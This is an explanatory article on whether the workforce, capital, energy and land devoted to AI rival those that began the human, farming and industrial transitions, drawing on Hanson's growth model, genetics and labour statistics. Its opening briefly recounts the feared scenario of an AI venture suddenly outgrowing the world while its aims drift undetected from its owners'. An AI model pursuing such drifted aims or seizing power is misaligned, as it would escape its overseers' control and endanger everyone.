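# Does AI development already rival past transformative transitions in workforce, capital, energy and land?

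## The claim and the argument it answers

Long histories of humanity usually single out three major transitions: the spread of modern humans, the start of farming, and industrialisation. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, expects artificial intelligence to bring a fourth. An online argument over how dangerous that might be led to the unusual claim that the workforce, physical capital, energy and land already devoted to AI match or exceed what the three earlier transitions began with.

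The argument started in early March 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when Hanson published a post titled "AI Risk, Again" on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He was answering people who feared that such systems might kill everyone and who wanted regulators to slow AI down until researchers had learned to control it. As he described the fear, a single small AI firm or project stumbles on one extremely potent innovation and suddenly "fooms," growing from tiny beside the world economy to more powerful than the rest of the world combined, including every other AI. For this to happen, he wrote, the venture would also have to keep its rivals from using the innovation during the explosion. Its system would have to be far smarter in most important areas, manage its enormous internal coordination problems, and be an agent with its own plans instead of a tool. For the outcome to be a catastrophe,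 ordinary testing would also have to miss that the system's aims had drifted from its owners'.

Hanson granted that all this is logically possible, but objected that it is very far from experience, in which ventures and innovations have always been small next to the world economy. He addressed the obvious counterexamples, the human, farming and industrial revolutions. He wrote that each probably did come from a single underlying innovation, but that these were the three biggest innovations in history, and that even then "large parts of the relevant prior world exploded together" and no tiny part suddenly exterminated all the rest.

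On LessWrong, a discussion site where many of the worriers write, one commenter quoted that passage and replied, "Really, though?" The commenter thought the passage held only if "suddenly" and "exterminating" were read much more strictly than Hanson reads them in his own work on long-run growth. The commenter wrote that humans began as perhaps a few thousand individuals in part of East Africa, farming began with 100,000 to a million people in Mesopotamia, and industry began with a few million in Britain, and that each went on to take over the world. In the commenter's account, other hominids survive only as some shared genes, and hunter-gatherers only as a few remnant peoples. The commenter called AI development "more distributed" but argued that its workforce, physical capital, energy and land, added up "using similar principles", would be comparable or significantly larger.

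The commenter gave no figures for AI. For the three earlier transitions, the comment gives a place, a headcount and, for humans and farmers, a total body weight. The weight for the first humans is roughly ten times too high, since a few thousand people weigh a few hundred tons, not a few thousand. The comment doesn't estimate the tools, fuel or land with which any of the three began. To test the claim, one has to work out what the "similar principles" are, then find the missing figures for both AI and the earlier transitions.

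Hanson had already debated this at length in 2008 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who later founded LessWrong, and both men compared AI with the largest changes they could think of. Hanson asked readers to imagine a company, UberTool, that got so good at making tools that it could enter and dominate most industries. He then asked what would convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance of doing so. Yudkowsky answered that it would have to be doing something of the same order as the invention of animal brains or human brains.

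### The three earlier transitions

Modern humans arose in Africa. A team from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology dated a skull from a Moroccan mine to at least 315,000 years ago, older than any other remains of the species, according to the anthropology magazine Sapiens. Most of the migration that populated the rest of the world happened about 50,000 to 70,000 years ago, and the other human species died out, leaving some of their genes in ours. The commenter's figure of a few thousand founders matches the genetic estimate given by In Africa's *Human Origins*. The commenter's claim of an East African birthplace is less certain, because Smithsonian Magazine describes a study of living people's DNA in which the best-fitting model had several origins within Africa.

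Hanson and the commenter mean different things by the human transition. In his 2008 Overcoming Bias post *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson put "humans" at about two million years ago, long before our own species existed, because he meant the first foragers who accumulated culture. The commenter mentions the disappearance of the other hominids, so evidently means modern humans. The claim about AI depends on the commenter's version, so that is the one to compare with AI.

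Farming began about ten thousand years ago, when people in and around Mesopotamia started growing cereals and keeping animals instead of hunting and gathering. It led to far more people, but the economic historian Brad DeLong writes in lecture notes for a Berkeley graduate course (DeLong (2026), in *WEEK 2*) that those who made the change got shorter, sicker and more unequal. He adds that for most of the period from 5000 BC to AD 1500, better technology increased the population without improving people's lives. Economists call such an economy Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, because whenever output rises, the population grows until the gain per person is gone.

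Industrialisation broke that pattern. It started in Britain a little over two hundred years ago, as coal and machines took over work that muscle, wind and water had done. Until then, average output per person worldwide had stayed between about 450 and 700 dollars a year (in 1990 prices). It reached about 870 dollars by 1870 and more than 7,600 by 2008.

### Hanson's growth modes

The history in Hanson's 2023 post rests on a model he built 25 years earlier. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised until the end of 2000), he tried to fit all of economic history with a few curves.

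No one measured output in the Stone Age, so Hanson began with a series by DeLong, who had estimated past output from estimates of past population. This works because most people in history lived close to subsistence, and when income per head hardly changes, output follows population. Hanson replaced the oldest figures with newer ones from genetics, which gave him 54 data points from two million BC to the present, in units of one person living at subsistence.

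A quantity grows exponentially when it doubles in a fixed time, as savings do at a constant rate of interest. Hanson supposed that each way of living has its own doubling time, and that a faster-growing way eventually overtakes a slower one. When he simply added such curves together he needed four to match the data, and one of the four, with a doubling time of 58 years, corresponded to nothing he could name. It seemed to be there only because plain addition makes transitions too abrupt. He preferred to combine the old mode's output *x* and the new mode's output *y* with a formula that can make the change sharp or gradual:

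$$C = (x^a + y^a)^{1/a}$$

When *a* is 1, this is ordinary addition. When *a* is very large, the total is whichever mode is bigger, so the economy switches at once. As *a* falls towards zero, the switch takes longer. The best-fitting value of *a* was 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. Hanson explains the difference by arguing that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, while better farming freed workers for industry and industry in turn improved farming.

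| Mode | Doubling time, three curves with the formula | Became the largest part | Doubling time, four curves added | Became the largest part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 230,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 860 years | 4700 BC |
| (no clear meaning) | – | – | 58 years | 1730 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 15 years | 1903 |

In the three-curve version, farming grew about 250 times faster than hunting, and industry about 140 times faster than farming. In the paper's final version, from December 2000, Hanson wrote more roughly that each mode multiplied world output by a few hundred and grew a hundred times faster than the one before. The three-curve version dates industry surprisingly late because it has a slow changeover. On that reading, the world was still partway between modes around 2000, so its economy doubled in roughly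 15 years instead of six.

Hanson then asked what would happen if the pattern repeated. The three-curve version gave a next doubling time of about two weeks, with the change likely to come within a century. Later, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), he expected growth to speed up between 60-fold and 250-fold, so that, in a passage quoted by Econlib (2008), an economy that now doubles in 15 years would double in "a week to a month". (His own factors give three weeks to three months.) In the 2023 post he wrote of a doubling "every few months or faster", beginning some time in the next few centuries. He also expected the changeover to take roughly a decade. That fits another pattern he reports in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, on Overcoming Bias, that each past transition took less time than one doubling under the old mode, since the present doubling time is 15 years.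 In another post on the blog, *Testing My Growth Model*, he put the changeover at five years.

None of this evidence supports very precise estimates. Hanson ran a fair test by refitting both versions with data only up to 1900. The four added curves then predicted that world output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, and it grew 37-fold. The version he prefers predicted 22-fold. He concedes in *Testing My Growth Model* that the data on foragers and early farmers are "pretty poor". A reader complained in the LessWrong thread on his post, *While I've written on this many times before*, that three past transitions are too few to determine the length of a fourth. Liron Shapira, replying the same month in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023), could find no rule for when one may extrapolate from economic eras. Hanson answered that his critics had no other basis for estimating such rates.

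An analysis for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy offers a different interpretation of the same record, in which growth has no separate modes and the economy has, on average, doubled faster the bigger it got. Hanson had tried a smooth accelerating curve of this kind, and it missed the data by 10% on average, compared with 1.8% for his four curves added together. But we should expect four curves to fit more closely because they have more numbers to adjust. The research group AI Impacts, in *Historical economic growth trends*, found it unclear how much weight any forecast should give to long-run trends.

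In Hanson's account, a new growth mode starts as a small sector that already grows at the new, faster rate long before anyone could notice it in the total. By his figures, farming drew level with hunting around 4856 BC and doubled every 909 years, while hunting barely grew. Five doublings earlier, around 9400 BC, farming's output was therefore about a thirtieth of hunting's. The commenter who pointed to the growth paper presumably had this in mind, that a minor part of the world grew until it was most of it. The model does not show how many people were in that part at the start, or how they came to prevail, because its data are totals for the whole world.

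### What the claim counts

The commenter proposed adding up workforce, capital, energy and land. Economists call these inputs, meaning what goes into producing something.

The workforce is the people who do the work, which in a bakery means the bakers and cashiers. Physical capital is the things people have made and use for years to produce other things, such as the oven and the delivery van. Flour is not physical capital, because the baker uses it up, and neither is money in the bank. Energy drives and heats the process, such as the gas that the oven burns. Land is the ground under the shop, not including the building.

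Some of these quantities are stocks, which exist at a given moment, and others are flows, which people add or use over a period. The baker's two ovens are a stock, while the third oven she buys this year is part of a flow, as is the gas she burns. Workers and land usually appear as stocks and energy as a flow, but capital can be measured either as equipment in place or as yearly spending on new equipment. It makes no sense to compare a flow with a stock, such as one year's spending on data centres with all the buildings and tools of eighteenth-century Britain.

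Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the value of everything a country produces in a year. If a bakery sells bread for $300,000 and spends $100,000 of that on flour and gas, it adds $200,000 to GDP, because the miller's and the gas company's output is counted separately. Hanson's "world product" is the same measure for the whole planet. By the Open Philanthropy figures, it was $74 trillion in 2019, twice its 2000 level. That doubling took 19 years, somewhat longer than the 15 that Hanson uses. Comparing an outlay with GDP shows its relative size, since a sum that would have ruined a small economy may be minor in a large one.

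The commenter's claim raises two questions. The first is whether AI's inputs are as large as those with which the earlier transitions began, which people could settle, at least roughly, if they agreed on how to count. The second is whether the answer matters, which depends on what Hanson was arguing. He wrote about one small venture outgrowing everybody else, whereas the commenter added up a whole field, across every company and country. Someone could accept every number in that sum and still doubt that any single venture is large, or that large inputs lead to large effects.

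## What counts as part of a transition

The commenter's unstated "similar principles" have to settle whom to count, whether to measure an input in absolute terms or as a share of the world's total at the time, which past moment to compare with 2026, and whether to count running a technology as well as developing it. The choice of whom to count can by itself change the answer by a factor of thousands, far more than any likely error in the data.

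### Originators, early core and reach

The originators of a transition are the people who invent and develop the new way of producing. In British steam power, they included Thomas Newcomen, a Devon ironmonger who built an engine in 1712 that pumped water out of a coal mine near Dudley, and James Watt, a Scottish instrument maker who patented a far more economical design in 1769. Watt and the manufacturer Matthew Boulton sold engines to mines and later to cotton mills. These men, their rivals and the mechanics who built the engines might number a few thousand at a generous count.

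The early core is the region or industry that first depends on the new way of producing. For steam, that means the mines and mills that used the engines, including their miners, spinners, buildings and coal. This core included hundreds of thousands of people, or millions if all of industrial Britain is counted. The reach is everyone whose life or work the transition eventually changes. For steam, that includes clerks who took the train to work, Indian weavers who lost their livelihoods to Lancashire cloth, and almost everybody alive now.

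| Boundary | Steam power | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Originators | Newcomen, Watt, their rivals, the engine builders | Researchers and engineers who design models and the chips that run them |
| Early core | The mines and mills that used engines, and their workers | AI firms, their data centres and suppliers, and businesses that already depend on AI |
| Reach | Everyone in an industrial economy | Everyone whose life or work AI ends up changing |

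Construction workers are hard to classify. A builder who pours the floor of a data centre does not develop AI, but he does the same job as the bricklayer who built an engine house, so both belong in the early core.

Three boundaries on each side allow nine comparisons, only three of which compare like with like. The whole AI industry, including its data centres, is thousands of times larger than Newcomen, Watt and their mechanics, while AI researchers alone are a tiny group next to the population of industrial Britain. Both results come from the choice of boundary, so someone could get either one without altering any figures.

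The commenter's headcounts for past transitions are for early cores. "A few million" in Britain can't mean inventors, and the 100,000 to a million people in Mesopotamia must be whole communities, including children. For AI, the commenter counts only the workforce "devoted to" its development, which is closer to counting the originators. This mismatch makes AI's workforce look too small by comparison, which works against the commenter's own claim. The distinction between originators and early core doesn't matter for modern humans, because the founders were also the first to live that way.

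The eventual reach of a transition can't be used to test the claim, because the claim is about how transitions begin, and the two sides disagree about how far AI will eventually reach.

### Size, timing and use

If a million people start a transition in a world of five million, and another million start one in a world of eight billion, the two are equal in absolute terms, but the first involves a fifth of humanity and the second about one person in 8,000. Because the modern world has more of nearly everything than the Stone Age had, absolute measures make AI look larger regardless of anything specific to AI, while shares tend to make earlier transitions look larger.

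Absolute amounts are the right measure for whether a company has enough chips and electricity to train a particular model, while shares are the right measure for whether AI is a tiny part of the world, which is what Hanson had in mind when he wrote that ventures have always been small. The commenter's headcounts and tonnages are absolute, so the two of them were partly addressing different questions. Shares also need a consistent denominator. Comparing steam's share of Britain's economy with AI's share of the world's would be unfair, because steam was a bigger part of Britain's economy than of the world's.

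AI in 2026 should be compared with the early years of each earlier transition, not with Britain in 1900 or farming under the Roman Empire. But it is hard to say when a transition began. Steam could start with Newcomen in 1712 or with Watt in 1769. Growth data don't settle the date, since British output was already growing by about 0.6% a year between 1476 and 1781, fast for a farming country, before growth rose to about 2%. AI's start is also unclear. If it began with the 1956 Dartmouth College workshop, since which researchers have used the name, AI is seventy years old. Seventy years after Newcomen's engine was 1782, when Watt was adapting his engines to turn machinery. If AI began in 2012, when neural networks trained on graphics chips began winning image-recognition contests, it is fourteen years old. The same age for steam, counting from Newcomen, was 1726, when the engines did little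 except pump water.

The transition to farming is better measured in millennia than in decades. Wild cereals drop their seeds when ripe, while domesticated ones hold them until harvest, which gives archaeologists a useful marker of the change. In *Current perspectives and the future of domestication studies*, Larson, Piperno and colleagues (2014) estimate that wheat, barley and rice took roughly 2,000 to 4,000 years to complete it. People in the Near East and China had planted and tended wild cereals for many centuries before fully domesticated ones appeared. At Hanson's growth rate for farming, 2,000 to 4,000 years is between two and four and a half doublings.

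Transitions could be compared at the same stage, such as when the new production method supplies 1% of all output, instead of by calendar time. This requires knowing how far AI has already progressed, which is part of what people want to learn from the comparison.

The last choice is whether to count the use of a technology as well as its development. AI companies need computers both to train a model, by adjusting it on huge quantities of data, and to run the finished model for customers. Training is like developing a steam engine, and running the model is like using the engine to power a mill. If the coal that mills burned counts towards steam, the electricity used to answer customers' questions must count towards AI. If only development counts, the energy total for steam includes just the coal that Watt and his rivals burned while testing engines. In practice development and use overlap,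 since Newcomen's engines drained the coal mines that supplied their own fuel. The commenter's phrase "AI development" could include use or exclude it, but a fair comparison must treat AI and past transitions the same way.

The comparison hardest to manipulate is therefore between the cores of two transitions, near the start of each. It includes use for both and gives both the amount and the share.

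### Where modern humans came from

The commenter placed the early core of each transition in a single small area, while Hanson thought that large parts of the world had changed together. Recent findings in genetics and archaeology don't fully support either view.

Many researchers now doubt that modern humans came from one well-mixed population in one part of Africa. *Did Our Species Evolve in Subdivided Populations across Africa* argued against this view in 2018, citing fossils and stone tools that differ greatly between regions. In *A weakly structured stem for human origins in Africa*, Ragsdale, Weaver and colleagues (2023) tested the idea on 290 genomes from Africa and Eurasia, including 44 new ones from the Nama people of southern Africa. They worked out the pattern of genetic variation that each of several possible population histories would produce. They then scored each history by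 its log-likelihood, which measures how probable the real data would be if that history were true. Scores closer to zero are better. A single source population scored about −189,300, while two ancestral populations that exchanged migrants for hundreds of thousands of years and later merged scored about −101,600. These ancestral populations were not very different from each other, and they account for only 1–4% of the genetic differences between living populations.

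Padilla-Iglesias, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Pan-African model explains Homo sapiens genetic and morphological evolution*, tried to find out where the process started. They used 1,242 dated archaeological finds to estimate which climates people could live in, then simulated how groups would have grown, moved and mixed as the climate changed. They used a neural network to compare how well simulations from four starting points reproduced the DNA of African hunter-gatherers. A start across the whole continent got a probability of 0.519, the south 0.263, the north 0.205 and East Africa, the commenter's choice, 0.012. This counts against East Africa but doesn't settle the case for a continent-wide start, because the single-region starts together still have almost half the probability. The simulations from all four starts had also become nearly identical by 200,000 years ago.

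The geneticist David Reich (2026), in *Hypothesis*, proposes something closer to the commenter's picture. He suggests that a single population expanded between 400,000 and 250,000 years ago, using a new toolmaking technique in which the stone is prepared before a flake is struck off. It interbred with the people it met in Africa and Europe, and in Europe the result was the Neanderthals. To see whether this was possible, he simulated Europe as a grid of 400 small populations, with the newcomers starting in one corner. They took over the whole grid but usually kept only a small fraction of their original genes, because the few newcomers at the edge of the advance had children with locals, and their descendants populated the next square. Reich says the simulation shows that the idea could work, not that it happened.

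His account would also explain a result from Cousins, Scally and Durbin's *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure* (2025). They found that everyone alive descends from two populations that separated about 1.5 million years ago and mixed again about 300,000 years ago, in a ratio of roughly 80 to 20. This mixture could come from one group that spread and absorbed its neighbours, or from several linked groups with no clear centre.

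Evidence from ancient southern Africans doesn't fit well with constant exchange across the continent. Jakobsson, Bernhardsson and colleagues (2025), in *Homo sapiens-specific evolution unveiled by ancient southern African genomes*, sequenced the genomes of 28 people who lived there between 10,200 and 150 years ago. Those who lived more than 1,400 years ago fall outside the range of genetic variation among people alive today. Their ancestors had separated from other groups about 300,000 years ago, and the team found no sign of migrants reaching them until about 1,400 years ago. The team suggests many different combinations of gene variants could make a modern human, in which case there was no single founding set.

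All of this concerns the origin of the species, which was a separate event from its spread. People outside Africa have less genetic diversity, which shows that the ancestors who left were few in number for a time. The commenter's small founding group therefore describes the migration better than the origin. The commenter is also close to right about what happened to the other hominids. *Tracing Neanderthal ancestry patterns through successive population expansions in Europe* reports that Neanderthals coexisted with the newcomers for several thousand years before dying out about 40,000 years ago, and about 2% of the DNA of people outside Africa still comes from them.

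### How many times farming began

People domesticated plants or animals independently in at least 11 regions of the Old and New Worlds, according to Larson and colleagues, in two main periods, about 12,000 to 9,000 and 7,000 to 4,000 years ago. Each region probably contained several separate sites of domestication, according to *Let's go fishing*. ISAW's *22 independent or nearly independent centers of plant domestication* (2025), a map from an institute for ancient history at New York University, shows twice as many regions, even though it covers only plants. Some of the difference arises because the map includes "nearly independent" centers. Villagers who heard about planting from their neighbours and then domesticated a local grass could be counted as having either invented farming or adopted it.

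Even in the region around Mesopotamia, which the commenter mentions, farming had several origins. It arose among genetically distinct peoples across the Fertile Crescent. Hunter-gatherers in Anatolia (now Turkey) took it up themselves, and their descendants carried it into Europe.

It's also hard to say who was a farmer. Gillis, Dal Corso and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling domestication*, object to sorting all societies into foragers and farmers, since many people tended wild plants or combined some farming with hunting and gathering. A headcount for the early core of farming could be far higher or lower depending on how much of their food people had to grow to count as farmers. Adding the other centres active in the earlier period would raise the commenter's figure, but adding those that began 7,000 years ago or later would break the rule about matching stages.

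### Replacement and imitation

The way a transition spread affects how much the size of its early core matters. If the first farmers multiplied and moved into new land, later farming grew directly out of that core. If foragers copied them instead, the new farmers brought their own labour and land, so the size of the original core is a poorer guide to what followed.

Farming spread across most of Europe mainly because farmers moved. LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025), in *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, simulated farmers spreading across a Europe full of foragers. The simulations matched both the speed of the advance, about a kilometre a year, and the ancestry of 618 people from the period only when farmers rarely taught or married foragers. In those simulations, fewer than one farmer in a thousand converted a forager to farming in any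 given year. *Local ancestry inference identifies robust evidence of selection in Neolithic Europe* estimates that the resulting ancestry was about 80% farmer and 20% forager.

But the foragers did not all vanish at once. Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues (2025), in *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion*, compared six scenarios for the farmers' advance along the Danube route with the DNA of 67 people. In the scenario that fit best, the two groups mixed little when farmers first arrived and more as they lived side by side. Their best estimate is that mixing kept increasing for about 1,750 years, with a range of 50 to 3,400 years.

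In some places foragers persisted or took up farming themselves. Olalde, Altena and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion*, report that newcomers replaced 70–100% of local ancestry across most of Europe. But in the wetlands of the lower Rhine and Meuse, people kept about half their forager ancestry for some 3,000 years longer. The team could trace the male line of 43 early men there, and all of these lines came from foragers, while most of the maternal lines came from farmers. Women from farming villages seem to have joined forager communities, and presumably brought what they knew about crops and animals. In the Baltic, the change was gradual and involved few or no incoming farmers, according to *Paleogenomic Evidence for Multi-generational Mixing between Neolithic Farmers and Mesolithic Hunter-Gatherers*.

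Both patterns occurred near each other in North Africa. At one early site in Morocco, people had about 80% European farmer ancestry. *Northwest African Neolithic initiated by migrants from Iberia and Levant* attributes the start of farming there to migrants, whom local groups soon copied. Lipson, Ringbauer and colleagues (2025) found in *High continuity of forager ancestry in the Neolithic of the eastern Maghreb* that Neolithic people in Tunisia were still mostly of local forager descent. At one Tunisian site, they kept sheep, goats and cattle but had no domesticated crops. The commenter's remark that hunter-gatherers are "basically gone" is therefore true of their way of life but less true of the people, many of whom have descendants among farmers.

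Industrialisation spread mainly by imitation. Britain tried to prevent this, and until 1824 its laws forbade skilled artisans to emigrate. Samuel Slater, who had served an apprenticeship in a Derbyshire cotton mill, left for America anyway in 1789 and rebuilt the spinning machines in Rhode Island. William Cockerill, a Lancashire mechanic, was building textile machinery in what is now Belgium by about 1800. France, the German states and others followed, and after 1868 Japan's new government hired foreign engineers and bought foreign machines. Belgians and Japanese became industrial themselves rather than disappearing as Neanderthals had. Industry did help settlers displace native peoples in North America and Australia, but in North America the displacement had begun long before steam power.

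Britain had been building steam engines for about 80 years when Slater and Cockerill set up their machines. The mills of Belgium and New England, the commenter's other two birthplaces, therefore belong to a later stage, and Britain alone is a reasonable early core.

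## People and other workers

The commenter's headcounts for the three earlier transitions are roughly right, but they cover different kinds of groups. The "few thousand" first humans are probably breeding adults, estimated from genetic data. The Mesopotamian figure covers whole communities, and the British figure fits Britain's industrial workforce better than its whole population.

### The first humans

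Nobody can count the people of 60,000 or 300,000 years ago from the few skeletons they left, so geneticists work backwards from the DNA of the living. A small population loses genetic variants by chance, because some people in every generation leave no children, and the variation that survives therefore gives a clue to how many ancestors there were. Geneticists express this as an effective population size. It is the number of individuals in an idealised population, where everyone breeds and mates at random, that would hold as much variation as the real one. In the simplest case

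$$\pi = 4N_e\mu$$

where $\pi$ is the fraction of DNA letters at which two randomly chosen copies of the genome differ, $N_e$ is the effective size and $\mu$ is the chance that a letter mutates in one generation. The 4 comes from tracing the two copies back to their last common ancestor. That takes $2N_e$ generations on average, and mutations have collected along both lines since. Two African copies differ at about one letter in 1,000, and the mutation rate is about 1.25 in 100 million, so the effective size comes out at 20,000. An older figure of 10,000, which still turns up in many books, depends on a mutation rate twice as high.

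The number of people alive was larger than the effective size of 20,000. Children and old people don't breed, some adults have many children while others have none, and generations with few people affect the effective size far more than generations with many, since variants lost in a crash don't come back when numbers recover. A population that stayed at 100,000 for nine generations and fell to 1,000 for one would average about 90,000 people but have an effective size of only about 9,000. Adults of breeding age make up perhaps a third of a human group, and in wild animals the effective size averages nearer a tenth of the true one, according to a 1995 review by the geneticist Richard Frankham. Those ratios give 60,000 to 200,000 living people. This could still be too high, because groups that rarely meet preserve different variants, and the formula then overstates the ancestors' numbers.

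Far fewer people left Africa. Most genetic studies estimate their effective population size at about 1,000 to 3,000, so the actual population was perhaps 3,000 to 30,000. The commenter's "few thousand" is near the bottom of that range and seems to be an effective size mistaken for a headcount.

The commenter's weight for the first humans, 3,000 tons, is too high for a few thousand people. At an average of 50 kilograms, children included, it is the weight of 60,000 people, which happens to match the low estimate for everyone alive when the species arose. The commenter's weight for farming is more accurate. Between 100,000 and a million people weigh 5,000 to 50,000 tons, so "tens of thousands" fits the upper part of the range.

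### Farmers and factory hands

Estimates of the Fertile Crescent's population usually multiply its area by a population density. The region covers roughly 500,000 square kilometres, and foragers on good land live at about one person per one to ten square kilometres, which gives 50,000 to 500,000 people when planting began. The population then grew over the millennia that domestication took, at least fourfold if it grew at Hanson's rate for farming. By about 7000 BC, the village of 'Ain Ghazal, in what is now Jordan, probably had a few thousand inhabitants. The commenter's 100,000 to a million is a fair range for the whole process, equal to 2% to 20% of a world population of about five million.

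Britain is much easier to count. It had about eight million people in 1760, 10.5 million at the first census in 1801 and 16.3 million in 1831, so the commenter's "a few million" is too low for the whole country. But the phrase fits the number of people working in manufacturing, mining and building, which the economic historians Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated at 1.4 million in 1801 and three million in 1831. Even these figures overstate the early core of the industrial workforce, since most industrial workers in 1801 were tailors, smiths and weavers who used no engine. Cotton mills had about 90,000 workers in 1806, many of them children, and coal mines perhaps 50,000.

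In 1801 about 4.8 million people in Britain, a little under half of the population, had work. If the same share worked in Mesopotamia, the commenter's early farmers would include about 50,000 to 500,000 workers, which is the range to compare with AI's workforce.

British inventors are the only originators for whom historians have anything like a list. Anton Howes gathered the careers of 1,452 people who improved some technique or product in Britain between 1547 and 1851. Ralf Meisenzahl and Joel Mokyr studied 759 mechanics and engineers born between 1660 and 1830, many of whom adapted other people's machines and made them work. More than 40% of those men never took out a patent, so a patent count would miss them. Both collections contain only people who left a record. If ten mechanics were forgotten for each one that Meisenzahl and Mokyr found, there were roughly 8,000, spread over several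 generations. A range of 1,000 to 10,000 originators seems safe.

### The people who work on AI

The AI laboratories are small employers that have grown fast. Anthropic had about 940 staff at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. OpenAI had roughly 4,500 in July 2026 (Palazzolo, 2026), but that figure may already be low, because Fortune (2026) reported in March that the company planned to reach about 8,000. Google DeepMind had around 6,000 people in 2025, and Meta's AI laboratory had just under 3,000 after cuts that October. With xAI, now part of SpaceX, the five come to about 20,000. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025) put the staff of all the leading laboratories at about 10,000, which is roughly what OpenAI and Anthropic now have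 between them.

Technical departments made up 56% of Anthropic's staff in 2026, down from 61% a year before, because sales, finance and recruiting grew faster, according to Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales*. If the share is similar at the other laboratories, about 11,000 people do technical work across the five.

Estimates of the number of AI researchers worldwide depend on who qualifies. *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 essay on LessWrong, attributes progress in AI's abilities to thousands or tens of thousands of human researchers. In 2025 the research-data company Digital Science counted about 30,000 active AI researchers in China alone. Economists sometimes use much broader definitions. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, counted everyone employed in occupations relevant to AI research,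 reasoning that each scientist produces ideas at a steady rate. The United States has around five million computing and mathematical jobs, but most people in them have never worked on AI. A more reasonable estimate is 30,000 to 100,000 researchers outside the big laboratories.

The suppliers employ far more people, but most of them also serve customers outside AI. Chip companies had over two million workers worldwide in 2021, according to the consultancy Deloitte. AI's share of them could be anywhere from a tenth to a half. The range is wide because AI chips bring in a lot of revenue but use fairly few silicon wafers, and the upper figure allows for workers in the factories that assemble servers. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, had 36,000 employees in early 2025, about 27,000 of them in research and development.

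The Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, forecast that the world's data centres would need nearly 2.3 million staff in 2025. A tenth to a half of them might serve AI. Construction employs additional people. OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, had more than 6,000 construction workers in 2025, and if 20 to 50 sites of that size are under way worldwide, they employ 120,000 to 300,000 people.

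Data labellers write, sort and grade the examples used to train models, usually as contractors paid by the task. One labelling company, Appen, used to advertise a pool of more than a million people, but many who register with such firms work a few hours and leave, and the same person often registers with several. The full-time equivalent may be nearer 100,000.

| Group | Low | High | Main overlap |
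|---|---|---|---|
| Five leading laboratories | 20,000 | 20,000 | Their researchers also appear in worldwide counts |
| Other AI researchers | 30,000 | 100,000 | Chip designers who publish research |
| Chip and server makers | 200,000 | 1,000,000 | Nvidia's AI researchers |
| Data-centre staff and builders | 350,000 | 1,450,000 | Cloud companies that also run laboratories |
| Data labellers | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | One person registered with several firms |
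| Total | 700,000 | 3,600,000 | |

The overlaps are small compared with the uncertainty about AI's share of chip and data-centre jobs, which accounts for most of the gap between the two totals. Neither total includes customers who already do their jobs through AI, though they also belong in its early core. Software developers are the clearest example. The survey firm SlashData estimated that there were about 47 million of them in 2025. If a tenth now work mainly by directing AI, including them would add nearly five million people and bring the high total to about eight million.

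### Digital workers

A headcount also leaves out much of the labour inside the laboratories, because AI systems now do it. In Anthropic's early years, its staff wrote their code and documents by hand, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. In September 2026 Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's code, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, and over the previous twelve months Anthropic took in $6.6 million of revenue per employee. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from 1% in March, though it is not fully autonomous in any part of it. The article also reports that about 30,000 agents, each a running copy of a model that carries out a task over many steps, were at work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time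 in August.

To turn agents into workers, researchers divide the computing power available by the computing power needed to do what one person does. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in autumn 2025 shows the steps:

1. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for running models, enough for roughly $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations a day at realistic rates of use.
2. Its model GPT-5 needed between 100 and 600 billion operations to produce one token, a fragment of a word. That allows 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Working instead from the number of ChatGPT messages gave about 20 trillion, and Epoch AI settled on 19 trillion.
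3. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens. On that basis, OpenAI could run 80 million workers.
4. But GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, in tests by the evaluation group METR. On that basis a working day costs 800,000 to eight million tokens, and the answer falls to between 2.4 and 24 million workers.

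Epoch AI combined the two into a central estimate of seven million, with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million. A cruder method, which divides the same computing power by a guess at the brain's computing power, gives only about 100,000. The largest uncertainty is in the last two steps, which depend on a judgment about how many of a model's tokens are equal to an hour of human thought.

*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), from the personal site 01.me, puts the worldwide number of digital workers in early 2026 at 6.8 million, no more than Epoch AI estimates for a single company. It allows each worker 57.6 million output tokens a month, or about 2.9 million per working day, close to the 2.7 million implied by Epoch AI's central estimate. The totals differ because 01.me assumes a smaller supply of tokens. At its rates, the whole world would produce about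 20 trillion tokens a day, while Google alone reported processing about 35 trillion a day in July 2025, though some of those may have been text its models read rather than wrote. One of the site's three methods starts from AI companies' revenue, which leaves out everything they give away or use themselves.

Epoch AI's figure also needs scaling up. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power in use at each of the five laboratories in December 2025, which totals 6.1 million H100 equivalents. If 44% of that was used to run models, as at OpenAI, and each chip supported as many workers as before, the five could have run about 40 million digital workers, with a range of about two million to 1.7 billion. Epoch AI says most AI chips are probably outside these laboratories.

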